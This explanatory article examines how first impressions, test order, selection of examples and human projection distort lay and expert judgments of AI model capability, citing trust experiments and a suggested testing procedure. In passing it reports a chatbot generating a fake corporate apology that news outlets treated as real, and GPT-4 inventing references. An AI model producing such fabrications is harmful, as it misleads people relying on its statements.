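# How first exposure to an AI model distorts lay and expert judgments of its capability

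## What a judgment of capability is, and how a first meeting can mislead it

An AI model's capability is what it can do on a specified kind of task under specified conditions, including the model version, the tools and time available, and the prompting (the wording of the request and anything supplied with it). Few people who hold an opinion about a model's capability have measured it. They formed their view by typing in some questions, watching a launch demonstration, or hearing about someone else's results. These first uses, demonstrations and reports are a person's first exposure to the model. The resulting view can be too high or too low, and it often guides decisions such as whether to give the model a task and how closely to check the result.

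### ELIZA and its first users

The problem is about as old as conversational software. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a program that accepted typed English and typed a reply. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how it worked. The program scanned a sentence for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank, and applied a template attached to that word. It could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

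The best-known set of templates, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the client's own statements back as questions. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum chose this setting because he needed one in which ignorance would not destroy the illusion of understanding. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. The setting therefore hid the failures that would have shown users what the program lacked.

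Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, described how his secretary asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to his program ELIZA, although she had watched him work on it over a long period and knew that it was a machine. In 1966 he had remarked that some other users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). Ten years after that remark, he wrote in a book of the "enormously exaggerated attributions" that even well-educated people make to a technology they do not understand (cited at length in Bonard, 2024, *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*). Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined as people's susceptibility to reading far more understanding than they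 should into words that a computer has strung together (reproduced in *The Limits of Computation*).

These reports are weaker evidence about judgments of capability than their fame suggests. In 1962 Weizenbaum proposed measuring how well a program fools people by multiplying the percentage of observers it fools by the time they take to catch on, but his 1966 and 1967 papers give no such figures for ELIZA. The secretary's request is also ambiguous. ELIZA printed its sessions on paper, and she may have wanted privacy for them, as people do for a diary, without believing that the program understood her. A more direct example of a judgment of capability comes from the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture summary of his 1976 book. It lists, among the reactions that shocked him, people's mistaken belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

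Weizenbaum's account of why the illusion persists is more useful than the anecdotes. A speaker makes assumptions, perhaps generous ones, about a conversational partner and keeps them as long as the replies fit. An odd reply may even raise the speaker's opinion of the partner, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. That opinion collapses only when the excuses become too many or contradict each other, and then it may collapse all at once.

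ELIZA could do very little, so nearly any mistake about it had to be an overestimate. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing current models to ELIZA is like comparing a 747 to the Wright brothers' plane. Because current models can do a great deal, a newcomer has as much room to underestimate them as to overestimate them.

### Once, under good conditions, reliably

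People confuse the claims that a model did something once, that it can do it under good conditions, and that it does it reliably, though each claim needs its own evidence.

Bonard tested ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 system, on a puzzle about implied meaning. Someone asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and is told that Joe forgot his wallet. The model correctly inferred that Joe probably didn't bring any. Bonard rightly acknowledged that it may have been lucky. One correct answer isn't enough to tell how often the model would succeed on another puzzle, or on the same one in different words.

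A claim about good conditions concerns what the model does with a suitable prompt, the right tools, enough time and perhaps several attempts. ELIZA also ran under good conditions, because newcomers were told before their first conversation to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were talking to one, and never to step out of that role. Weizenbaum reported that when they did step out, the replies got worse remarkably quickly. The sample conversation he published is fair evidence of what the program could do with a user who played the patient, but poor evidence of how it would respond to someone who just wanted to talk about the weather.

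Reliability means a high success rate on the tasks of ordinary use, including badly worded ones. The gap between this and success under good conditions can be very large. Suppose a model gets a task right on half of its attempts, each independent of the others. A user who makes five attempts and can recognise a correct answer will get at least one with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, while a user who accepts the first answer without checking will be wrong half the time. Long jobs widen the gap. If a job has ten steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the job without error about 35% of the time.

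Which claim matters depends on the use. A model that succeeds now and then is useful to a mathematician who can check its proofs, but not to a payroll office. Weizenbaum similarly argued that understanding in a machine must always mean understanding "as limited by some objective".

### What ten tries can establish

A first session is a small sample of the tasks a person might give the model. Even if the person drew the tasks at random, chance alone would leave a lot of uncertainty about the model's capability.

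Take 9 successes in 10 random trials. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, after the statistician Edwin Wilson. With p for the observed success rate, n for the number of trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 10, this gives 0.79 ± 0.19, or about 60% to 98%. Over many repetitions, intervals made this way contain the true rate roughly 95% of the time. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 71% to 109%, which is one reason to avoid it for small samples.) Nine successes in ten tries are thus compatible with two models that few people would treat alike, one that fails two times in five and one that fails one time in fifty.

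| Result in random trials | 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 79% |
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |

A real first session is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because people don't choose its tasks at random. They ask about what they happen to know or paste in a riddle from a friend, and they often put everything into one conversation, where an early answer influences later ones. The interval accounts only for chance variation among tasks of the kind sampled. It doesn't cover other kinds, so ten good limericks are almost no evidence of a model's skill with tax returns.

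### Terms for what can go wrong

Some of the vocabulary for these errors comes from psychology and statistics, and some from work on AI.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predictions come true. A person who says they are 80% sure that a model will complete each of fifty tasks is well calibrated at that level if it completes forty. If it completes only twenty-five, the person was overconfident in the model.

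*Anchoring* means adjusting too little from an initial value or impression when later evidence arrives. For example, someone decides after one afternoon that a model gets nine spreadsheets in ten right, then watches it get only 20 of the next 40 right, and still says "eight in ten". A *primacy effect* is extra weight given to what a person saw first, and a *recency effect* is extra weight given to what they saw last. Suppose two people see the same ten answers, eight good and two bad, but one sees the bad answers first and the other sees them last. The first person will end up with the lower opinion of the model if primacy is stronger, and the second will if recency is. Anchoring and primacy overlap in practice, and a study that measures only final opinions often cannot distinguish them.

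The *novelty effect* is a change in interest, effort or rating that is caused by a tool being new and that fades with use. For example, an office worker might write careful prompts in the first week and rate the model nine out of ten. By the sixth week, the worker writes prompts half a line long and rates the model six, though the model hasn't changed.

*Selection neglect* means treating chosen examples as if they were a random sample. For example, a viewer might take five flawless clips in a launch video as five successes in five attempts, when the company may have made fifty.

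The *jagged frontier* is the uneven pattern in which a model fails some tasks that people find easy and does others that they find hard. A model might draft a sound contract and then miscount its clauses. This pattern makes it unreliable to assume, as people habitually do, that what is hard for people is hard for a model.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or more reasoning time. If a model gets a long multiplication wrong in a one-line reply but right with a calculator, the first result was partly due to the setup.

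### Errors in both directions

When people expect too much of an AI model, the usual reason is its fluent language. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, argue that people, from infancy, take the ability to converse as one of the strongest signs of a mind. Large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) converse very well, and their false statements read as smoothly as their true ones. In 2024 tests that the paper cites, OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, invented between 11% and 43% of the references in its lists, although the instructions asked for real ones. An invented reference looks like a real one, so a newcomer has to search for it to find out that it doesn't exist.

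People who have used chatbots before can also misjudge them. In January 2026 several large news outlets reported that the company xAI had apologised for sexualised images its chatbot Grok had generated, or was fixing the safeguards. xAI had issued no such statement. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) traced the reports to a post that Grok had generated after a user requested a "heartfelt apology". The journalists were hardly new to chatbots, but they reasoned as a newcomer would. Because the text sounded like a company statement, they took the model to be capable of reporting what the company was doing.

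People have also long underestimated machines. Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed judging machines by their conversation, wrote in 1948 that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that someone who has found out the rules of its behaviour has little temptation to call it intelligent. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, sees this as one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges, since he thought experts were biased towards seeing too little intelligence. Gonçalves connects the passage with what researchers later called the AI effect, where people say a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then reclassify the task. Weizenbaum knew this reaction too and wanted to provoke it: once a program's workings are plain, the observer thinks "I could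 have written that" and sees the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent.

That reaction was correct for ELIZA, whose rules were simple enough to show that the program understood nothing. It is a much worse guide to current models. Nobody can tell from the billions of numbers inside a neural network which tasks it will complete, and saying that a model "only predicts the next word" describes how it produces text but doesn't establish whether the text will be right. Bonard therefore warns against both anthropomorphism and what he calls chauvinism, the arbitrary refusal to credit a machine with an ability that its behaviour supports.

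In everyday use, people can underestimate a model without any philosophical argument. A person may ask one question, get a silly mistake, and close the window. One failure in one random trial leaves a 95% interval of 0% to 79% for the success rate, so the model might still succeed at that kind of task three times in four. One impressive answer leaves an equally wide interval, from 21% to 100%. People can lose out by giving up too soon. Reinecke and colleagues note cases in which students would have earned better marks if they had trusted a model's output more.

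### What counts as distortion

To say that first exposure distorted a judgment, one needs something to compare the judgment with. There are two comparisons, and they can disagree.

One way to check a judgment of capability is to compare it with measured performance. Someone draws tasks at random from the stated kind, runs the model on them under the stated conditions, and counts the successes. If a person believes that the model succeeds 95% of the time, but it succeeds on only 70% of several hundred tasks, the belief is distorted, even if the person arrived at it sensibly.

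The other comparison is with the evidence the person had. If a person starts out treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate is 50%. After the model succeeds in 9 of 10 random trials, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence) raises the expected rate to (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%. A person who moves only to 55% has revised too little, and one who moves to 99% too much. The right amount depends on what the person already knew. If they had earlier evidence equivalent to 20 trials, half of them successes, the same ten results would justify a move only to 19/30, or 63%.

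Good reasoning can still lead to a wrong belief. A model with a true success rate of 65% will succeed in at least nine of ten trials about 9% of the time, and a careful newcomer who sees nine successes will estimate its success rate at 83%. More trials would correct that estimate, but they would help less if the person had already seen many and still held to the first impression.

A large change of mind is not in itself a distortion. The newcomer who went from 50% to 83% was right to move that far, and someone who last used a chatbot in 2023 and tries a current one has good reason to move further. A survey that finds big shifts in opinion after people try a model can't show that they made an error unless it also includes either the model's measured performance or a record of what people believed beforehand and what they then saw.

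## Choosing the first tests and their order

A short calculation shows how much a primacy or recency effect could change a judgment. Suppose two people watch a model succeed at seven of ten tasks. One sees the seven successes first, and the other sees the three failures first.

| | Successes first | Failures first |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after 3 trials | 100% | 0% |
| Success rate after 10 trials | 70% | 70% |
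| Final judgment if the first 3 trials get half the weight | 79% | 50% |
| Final judgment if the last 3 trials get half the weight | 50% | 79% |

The lower two rows illustrate a primacy effect and a recency effect. If the first three trials get half the weight, the person who saw the successes first averages 3 out of 3 with 4 out of the remaining 7 and estimates a 79% success rate. The other person averages 0 out of 3 with 7 out of 7 and estimates 50%. Weighting every trial equally gives both of them 70%. Bayes' rule also gives the same estimate for both orders, as long as the model stays the same and no trial influences the next. Order is evidence only when one of those conditions fails, for example because the company updated the model halfway through, or because the person ran all ten tasks in one conversation.

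Someone who stops testing early can misjudge a model even without bias. If a model succeeds at seven of ten tasks and the tasks come in random order, the first three results will all be successes 29% of the time, or (7 × 6 × 5)/(10 × 9 × 8), and all failures less than 1% of the time.

### When the first results weigh more

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested the effect of order using a working model and its real errors. Users of their cooking-video search tool picked an action, an object and a location, and a neural network sorted 30 videos into those that matched and those that didn't. Participants used the tool to decide whether a restaurant's kitchen staff had followed each rule on a list, such as one that staff may cut carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the network recognised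 reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified, such as pineapples.

The experiment used a 2×2 design that crossed two presentation orders with two versions of the tool. Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 saw the network's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations of the network's answers, which showed the video segments it had used, its best guesses about what was happening in them, and its confidence in each component.

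Students who saw the network's strengths first got more of the rules wrong than those who saw its weaknesses first. But the students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how accurately the network recognised the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates. Order made no detectable difference to estimates for the things the network was bad at. The effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in mistakes, and about as much in the estimates, once the effect of explanations was set aside.

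Nourani and colleagues interpret the extra mistakes as over-reliance. That is plausible, since the students who saw the network's strengths first also reported using the explanations more. But it is still an inference, because the two groups didn't differ in how many searches they ran per rule, and the published measures don't include how often a student accepted a wrong answer from the network.

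The explanations did not remove the order effect. They had no significant effect on mistakes or on estimates of the network's accuracy. When students predicted whether the network would match a video frame to a search, they were correct about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But the students who had seen explanations were more confident in those predictions.

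To form a first impression, a person must also be able to tell a success from a failure. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods to 56 novices and to 55 people with at least a year of university coursework in entomology. Each picture came with a label, supposedly from an image classifier. The researchers had written the labels themselves, 19 right and 21 wrong, and showed either all the right ones first or all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

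People who knew insects and saw the errors first started with low trust and raised it only slightly, although the last 19 labels were all correct. At the end, 11 of these 27 people expressed strong distrust, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but had already found the misidentifications "too scandalous". People who also knew insects but saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of 28 described that change themselves.

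The novices' trust did not differ significantly between the two orders, but they overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both. In their 2021 paper, Nourani and colleagues say these novices adjusted their trust to what they observed. The 2020 results instead suggest that the novices couldn't recognise many of the errors, so it hardly mattered when the errors came.

Both experiments took about 20 minutes. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions in one week. In each session, participants had two clients and had to find the one house among twelve that met each client's requirements. They could search by hand or ask an automated adviser. Within a session, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and the researchers used all eight possible sequences, from 000 (wrong in all three sessions) to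 111 (right in all three). Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after every session.

When only one of the three sessions was good, average trust over the week was higher if that session came first (group 100) than if it came last (group 001). Average trust in group 100 did not differ significantly from that in group 011, which had received twice as much good advice. When two sessions were good, their order had no detectable effect on average trust (groups 110, 101 and 011). In group 011, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, although the researchers had predicted that a faulty start would prevent recovery.

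The advantage of group 100 is weaker evidence of a lasting first impression than it looks. The comparison averages three questionnaires, so a good first session, which can raise all three scores, can affect the result more than a good third session, which can raise only the last. Group 100 could therefore have the higher average even if its members ended the week with the lower opinion, and their trust did fall once the advice turned bad.

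### When the last results weigh more

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (2024), found the opposite pattern. The 53 people in their analysis watched six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. The arm succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Depending on the group, the failures came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Viewers rated the robot's competence after each video, then played a short memory game and rated the robot as a whole.

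People who saw the failures last rated the robot's overall competence at 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.93 for those who saw them first and 2.88 for those who saw them in the middle. Trust followed the same pattern, at 2.59 when the failures came last, 3.68 when they came first and 3.65 when they came in the middle. Early failures did not appear to do more harm than failures in the middle.

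After each video, the same people gave ratings that averaged 3.61 when the failures came late, 3.46 when they came early and 3.73 when they came in the middle, with no significant difference. On the matching question at the end, the group that saw the failures last dropped to 2.18, while the other two groups stayed close to their earlier averages. The late-failure group had judged each video much as the others did, and the distortion appeared when they summed up from memory.

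A severe error may leave a stronger impression than a trivial one. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the result of Luebbers and colleagues with an earlier robot study by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end. In the paper's own experiment, 364 participants each saw an image classifier label 14 pictures. In most groups, the classifier raised one false alarm, which was either severe or minor and came first, last or at a random point. The scenario was either screening for military threats or moderating social media for children.

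Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest after a severe error in the last picture, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a minor error in the same position. Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting, and the significant contrasts that Freel and colleagues list do not include one between early and late severe errors. When they left out the groups that saw no error, the interaction between severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). So the study supports the claim that a severe late error lowers trust, but it doesn't refute the result from Rossi and colleagues. In the social media setting, some people who saw an early error changed their minds, including one for whom the classifier went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

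### What might explain the conflict

The timing of ratings matters, but it doesn't determine whether early or late performances will carry more weight. Luebbers and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which people watched a video of an ultimate Frisbee player whose skills appeared in rising or falling order of quality. Judgments made once, at the end, showed a primacy effect, while judgments made after each skill showed no order effect. In the robot experiment, a single rating at the end showed a recency effect instead, and the average of ratings made along the way again showed no order effect. Both results support rating each attempt when it happens.

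Repeated ratings can still be distorted by a first impression. The entomologists rated their trust eight times and showed the effect of a bad start. They were rating the classifier as a whole each time, so an early impression could influence every later answer. Viewers of the robot, by contrast, were rating the video they had just watched.

The severity of errors might explain some of the disagreement, though in one study severe errors had the most effect when they came early, and in another when they came late. Severity can also make a drop in trust reasonable rather than a distortion. A user who becomes more cautious after a dangerous error than after a harmless one may be correctly weighing the harm a failure could do, even if both models have the same success rate.

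Familiarity with the domain looks like a more promising explanation. Anyone can see that a robot has delivered nothing, but most people can't tell when a butterfly is mislabelled. People can also miss flaws in written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied how people respond to flawed step-by-step reasoning from a model. Participants who spotted the flaw reported much lower trust, while those who missed it trusted the model nearly as much as people did when the reasoning was sound. A tester who can't detect failures will record a run of successes whatever order the tests come in.

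The largest of these studies suggests that order effects can also be very small. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a simulated model had drawn a box around a face, and they either confirmed the box or moved it. In the first experiment, the model placed the box correctly in 60% of 40 pictures. Its accuracy either rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed level.

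At the end, the three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7, but their behaviour differed. On difficult pictures with a misplaced box, people who had seen most of the errors early stayed closer to their own judgment, and their final box overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants between two sessions that the model had been updated. The model's accuracy in the first session then had no significant effect on how far people agreed with it in the second, possibly because they had reset their expectations.

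Pesenti and colleagues point out that people in the cooking experiment chose what to inspect and could not correct the model, whereas their own participants had to respond to every picture. Having to commit to an answer each time may keep people focused on each case, but this is a guess, since the two studies also differed in task, model and participants.

The order experiments above used a video search tool, simulated image classifiers, a housing adviser and a robot, so applying their results to a current chatbot is an extrapolation. More recent work with language models supports one part of the advice, which is to find out the right answer straight away. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied how often an adviser was right rather than the order of its successes. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five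 science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that has since been retired, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

Students switched to the model's answer on that last question 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% if it had been right on none. So they learned from its record, but they still switched surprisingly often after it had been wrong every time. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, the record no longer helped people decide when to follow the advice. They followed a consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%.

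### How experts test on release day

Experienced testers usually keep a stock of questions whose answers they know and whose results with earlier models they remember. For example, when xAI released its model Grok 3 in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former director of AI at Tesla, had early access and posted the results of what he called a "quick vibe check" (Tom's Hardware (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks*). It took him about two hours. The programmer Simon Willison called it the most detailed analysis he had seen (Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*).

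Such tests mattered more because there was little other evidence. According to Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, xAI launched the model with four language evaluations, while comparable models had come with 10 to 20.

Most of Karpathy's notes appear in *go grok yourself*, a LessWrong post about the release of Grok 3. Grok 3 did well on a question about the board game Settlers of Catan and solved several tic-tac-toe positions. Karpathy then asked for three "tricky" tic-tac-toe boards, and both Grok 3 and o1-pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, produced nonsense. Grok 3 failed to decode a message hidden in an emoji, even with a strong hint. It miscounted the letters in "LOLLAPALOOZA" and output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, but it got both right when he switched on Thinking, a mode for reasoning at length before answering.

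In the hardest test, Grok 3 had to use a research paper to estimate the computation used to train GPT-2, an early language model. The paper doesn't state all the figures, so Grok 3 had to find some, estimate others and do the arithmetic. It succeeded only with Thinking turned on, and o1-pro failed. Karpathy concluded that Grok 3 with Thinking was around the level of OpenAI's strongest models and slightly better than reasoning models from DeepSeek and Google. He added that models may answer differently each time and that people should wait for more evaluations.

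A newcomer could copy much of this. He gave the same task to other models, which showed whether a failure was specific to Grok 3 or common at the time. He reported failures as well as successes, and repeated failed tasks in a different mode to see whether the model could do them at all. One early user in the same post, who had no access to Thinking, found Grok 3 "hopeless at everything I've tried".

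But Karpathy didn't design the check to measure a success rate or present it as doing so. His notes give one outcome for most tasks. If he ran the training estimate once on each model, Grok 3 and o1-pro could be equally good at it even though one succeeded and the other failed. He also raised the difficulty after a success. This is an efficient way to find where a model begins to fail, but a tester who keeps doing it will nearly always finish on a failure, whatever the model's success rate on ordinary work.

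Expectations also affect how experts describe what they see. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, watched xAI's live demonstration and thought it looked like "a formulaic carbon copy of many other demos" (Marcus, in *Grok 3 Hot Take*). He later wrote that Karpathy had been able to examine the model in more depth, but that their assessments were compatible. Both judged Grok 3 competitive but not far ahead, though the tone of their verdicts alone would suggest that they disagreed.

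### A procedure for the first session

An ordinary user can avoid several of these problems with a sheet of paper and about ten tasks.

1. List the tasks before the first try. Take them from the work the model would actually do, in roughly the proportions in which that work comes up, and include some that seem too easy and some that seem too hard. Choose tasks with answers you can check, because a novice looking at insect labels learns little from any number of trials. For each one, write down what will count as a success, which version and mode of the model you will use, and which tools it will have.

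2. Write a forecast beside each task, as a probability of success. "90%" for a letter to a customer and "30%" for reconciling two spreadsheets will do. The forecasts preserve what you believed before you saw any results, which is otherwise easy to misremember. Their sum is the number of successes you expect. If ten forecasts add up to 5.5 and the model succeeds seven times, it did somewhat better than you thought. The individual forecasts also show where you were wrong, which matters because people tend to generalize too freely from one answer to other tasks.

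3. Randomize the order by drawing numbered slips or using a random number generator. This stops you from opening with the task most likely to impress you or the one most likely to catch the model out. It doesn't guarantee a balanced start, so decide in advance to finish the list. If several people are testing the model, give each of them a different random order. Start a new conversation for every task, so that one answer can't influence the next.

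4. Score each trial at once, before starting another. Check the answer against a reliable source and mark it as a success or a failure by the standard you wrote down. Don't rate the model as a whole yet. Note severe errors in a separate column, since one dangerous answer may rule out a use that the success rate alone would allow. If you want to retry a failed task with a better prompt or a longer reasoning time, do it after the list is finished and record it as a separate result.

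5. Total at the end, from the sheet and not from memory. Seven successes in ten give a rate of 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 40% to 89% if the tasks are a fair sample of the work. If that range is too wide for the decision at hand, draw up a second list and run it the same way. Keep both sheets, because the same tasks will be useful for checking whether your opinion, or the model, has changed after some weeks of use.

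## Inferring from a few answers to tasks not yet tried

Scoring a model on ten tasks gives a success rate for tasks like those ten. Testers will eventually want the model to do something else, and will guess how well it will do from the answers they have seen. They can guess badly even if they scored every answer correctly. For example, they may trust a model with a tax calculation because it solved physics problems, or not trust it with anything because it miscounted the letters in a word.

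### What people conclude from one answer

The human generalization function is the rule by which people, having seen a model answer one question, change their belief about another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, introduced the term and measured the function with an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that a large language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. If b(x | f) is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) is the same belief after seeing the model's answer to question x′, the change is

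Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models. The tasks ranged from law and literature to arithmetic. The survey didn't name a specific model, so the answers show what people expected of language models in general.

For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people didn't change their estimate. That is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is hardly evidence about arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of such pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and took most of the later pairs from those it ranked highest. The finished dataset therefore contains far more changed estimates than a random sample would.

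People generalized consistently enough for BERT to predict fairly well when their beliefs would change. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the first answer was right. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability that a belief would change was higher after a wrong answer (0.46) than after a right one (0.32). Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained on pairs picked to produce changes, but the gap between them matches a pattern in the survey data. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect what people expected in chemistry, while a wrong answer was more likely to.

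Some of these inferences failed badly. After people saw Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly track one football player through a series of position swaps, they became more confident that it could do the same for a teammate. But it got the teammate's position wrong in a nearly identical question. Llama-2 also correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy, then failed to identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly immoral.

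### How a better model can give worse results

A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) measures a model's average success over questions that somebody chose in advance. Vafa and colleagues point out that in ordinary use people choose the questions, and that their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Performance on the tasks people choose is then

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where the sum runs over all questions x. Here t(x, f(x)) is 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of the person's requests to that model that consist of question x. On a benchmark, a fixed share p(x) replaces h(x | f). A model that gets more questions right always scores at least as well on the benchmark, but it can score worse in use if its successes lead people to give it the wrong questions.

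In their example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The better one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose the three kinds of question are equally common.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | right | right |
| Single-variable calculus | wrong | wrong |
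| Multivariable calculus | wrong | right |
| Score on all three kinds | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Questions the user gives it | arithmetic only | all three kinds |
| Score on those questions | 100% | 2/3 |

The user quickly sees that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic. After seeing the better model solve multivariable problems, the same user assumes it can do all of mathematics and gives it problems it can't solve, so a third of its answers are wrong.

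The last row leaves out the work that the user still has to do. With 100 questions of each kind, the better model answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly, while the weaker one answers 100 correctly and leaves the other 200 to the user. The better model is still more useful if the user can spot a wrong answer quickly, but not if the answers go unchecked into the design of a bridge.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models of the time. They scored how well each model's answers matched BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Each question adds b to the score if the model was right and α(1 − b) if it was wrong, where b is the estimated belief that the model would succeed. They divided the total by its maximum so that it falls between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to the model's mistakes, and corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only when at least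 α/(1 + α) sure of a correct answer.

For a user with a threshold of 50%, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At a threshold of 99%, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 the worst, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. At a threshold of 99%, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. It is close to the average doubt people would have had about those questions, roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. This tiny gap comes from 500 sampled pairs, with BERT used in place of people. Dividing by the maximum also removes most of the advantage of making fewer mistakes. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 20% of questions and a weak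 one on 60%, and people expect success on 62% and 61% of those questions respectively. People would then wrongly trust the strong model on about 12% of all questions and the weak one on about 37%. The result does suggest that people were no better at guessing where a strong model would fail than where a weak one would.

People can also lose the benefit of a better model by checking its work too little. Qi and Wang (2026) analyse this mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. They consider a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project done with an AI system. If the worker judges the system accurately, a more capable system raises total output. If the worker overrates it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable system lowers total output. A worker who underrates the system still gains from improvements,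 but more slowly. Because the analysis includes no experiment, it shows that such losses are possible but not how often they occur.

### Assuming that a model finds hard what people find hard

Nearly everyone who can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, so it is reasonable to infer the second ability from the first when judging a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the habit of applying such inferences to machines, which means assuming that tasks that are hard, easy or similar for people are also hard, easy or similar for an AI model.

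They describe it with a simple model of ability and difficulty. Each person or machine has one level of ability θ within a subject, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success p(θ, δ) rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They also assume that a success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. Designers of school tests rate students with models of this kind. Projection enters through the difficulty that a user has in mind when judging an AI system:

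perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

When λ = 0, the user judges the system without assuming it resembles a person, and when λ = 1, the user judges it as they would a person.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave all the problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of both the problems that nearly everybody solved and those that nearly everybody got wrong.

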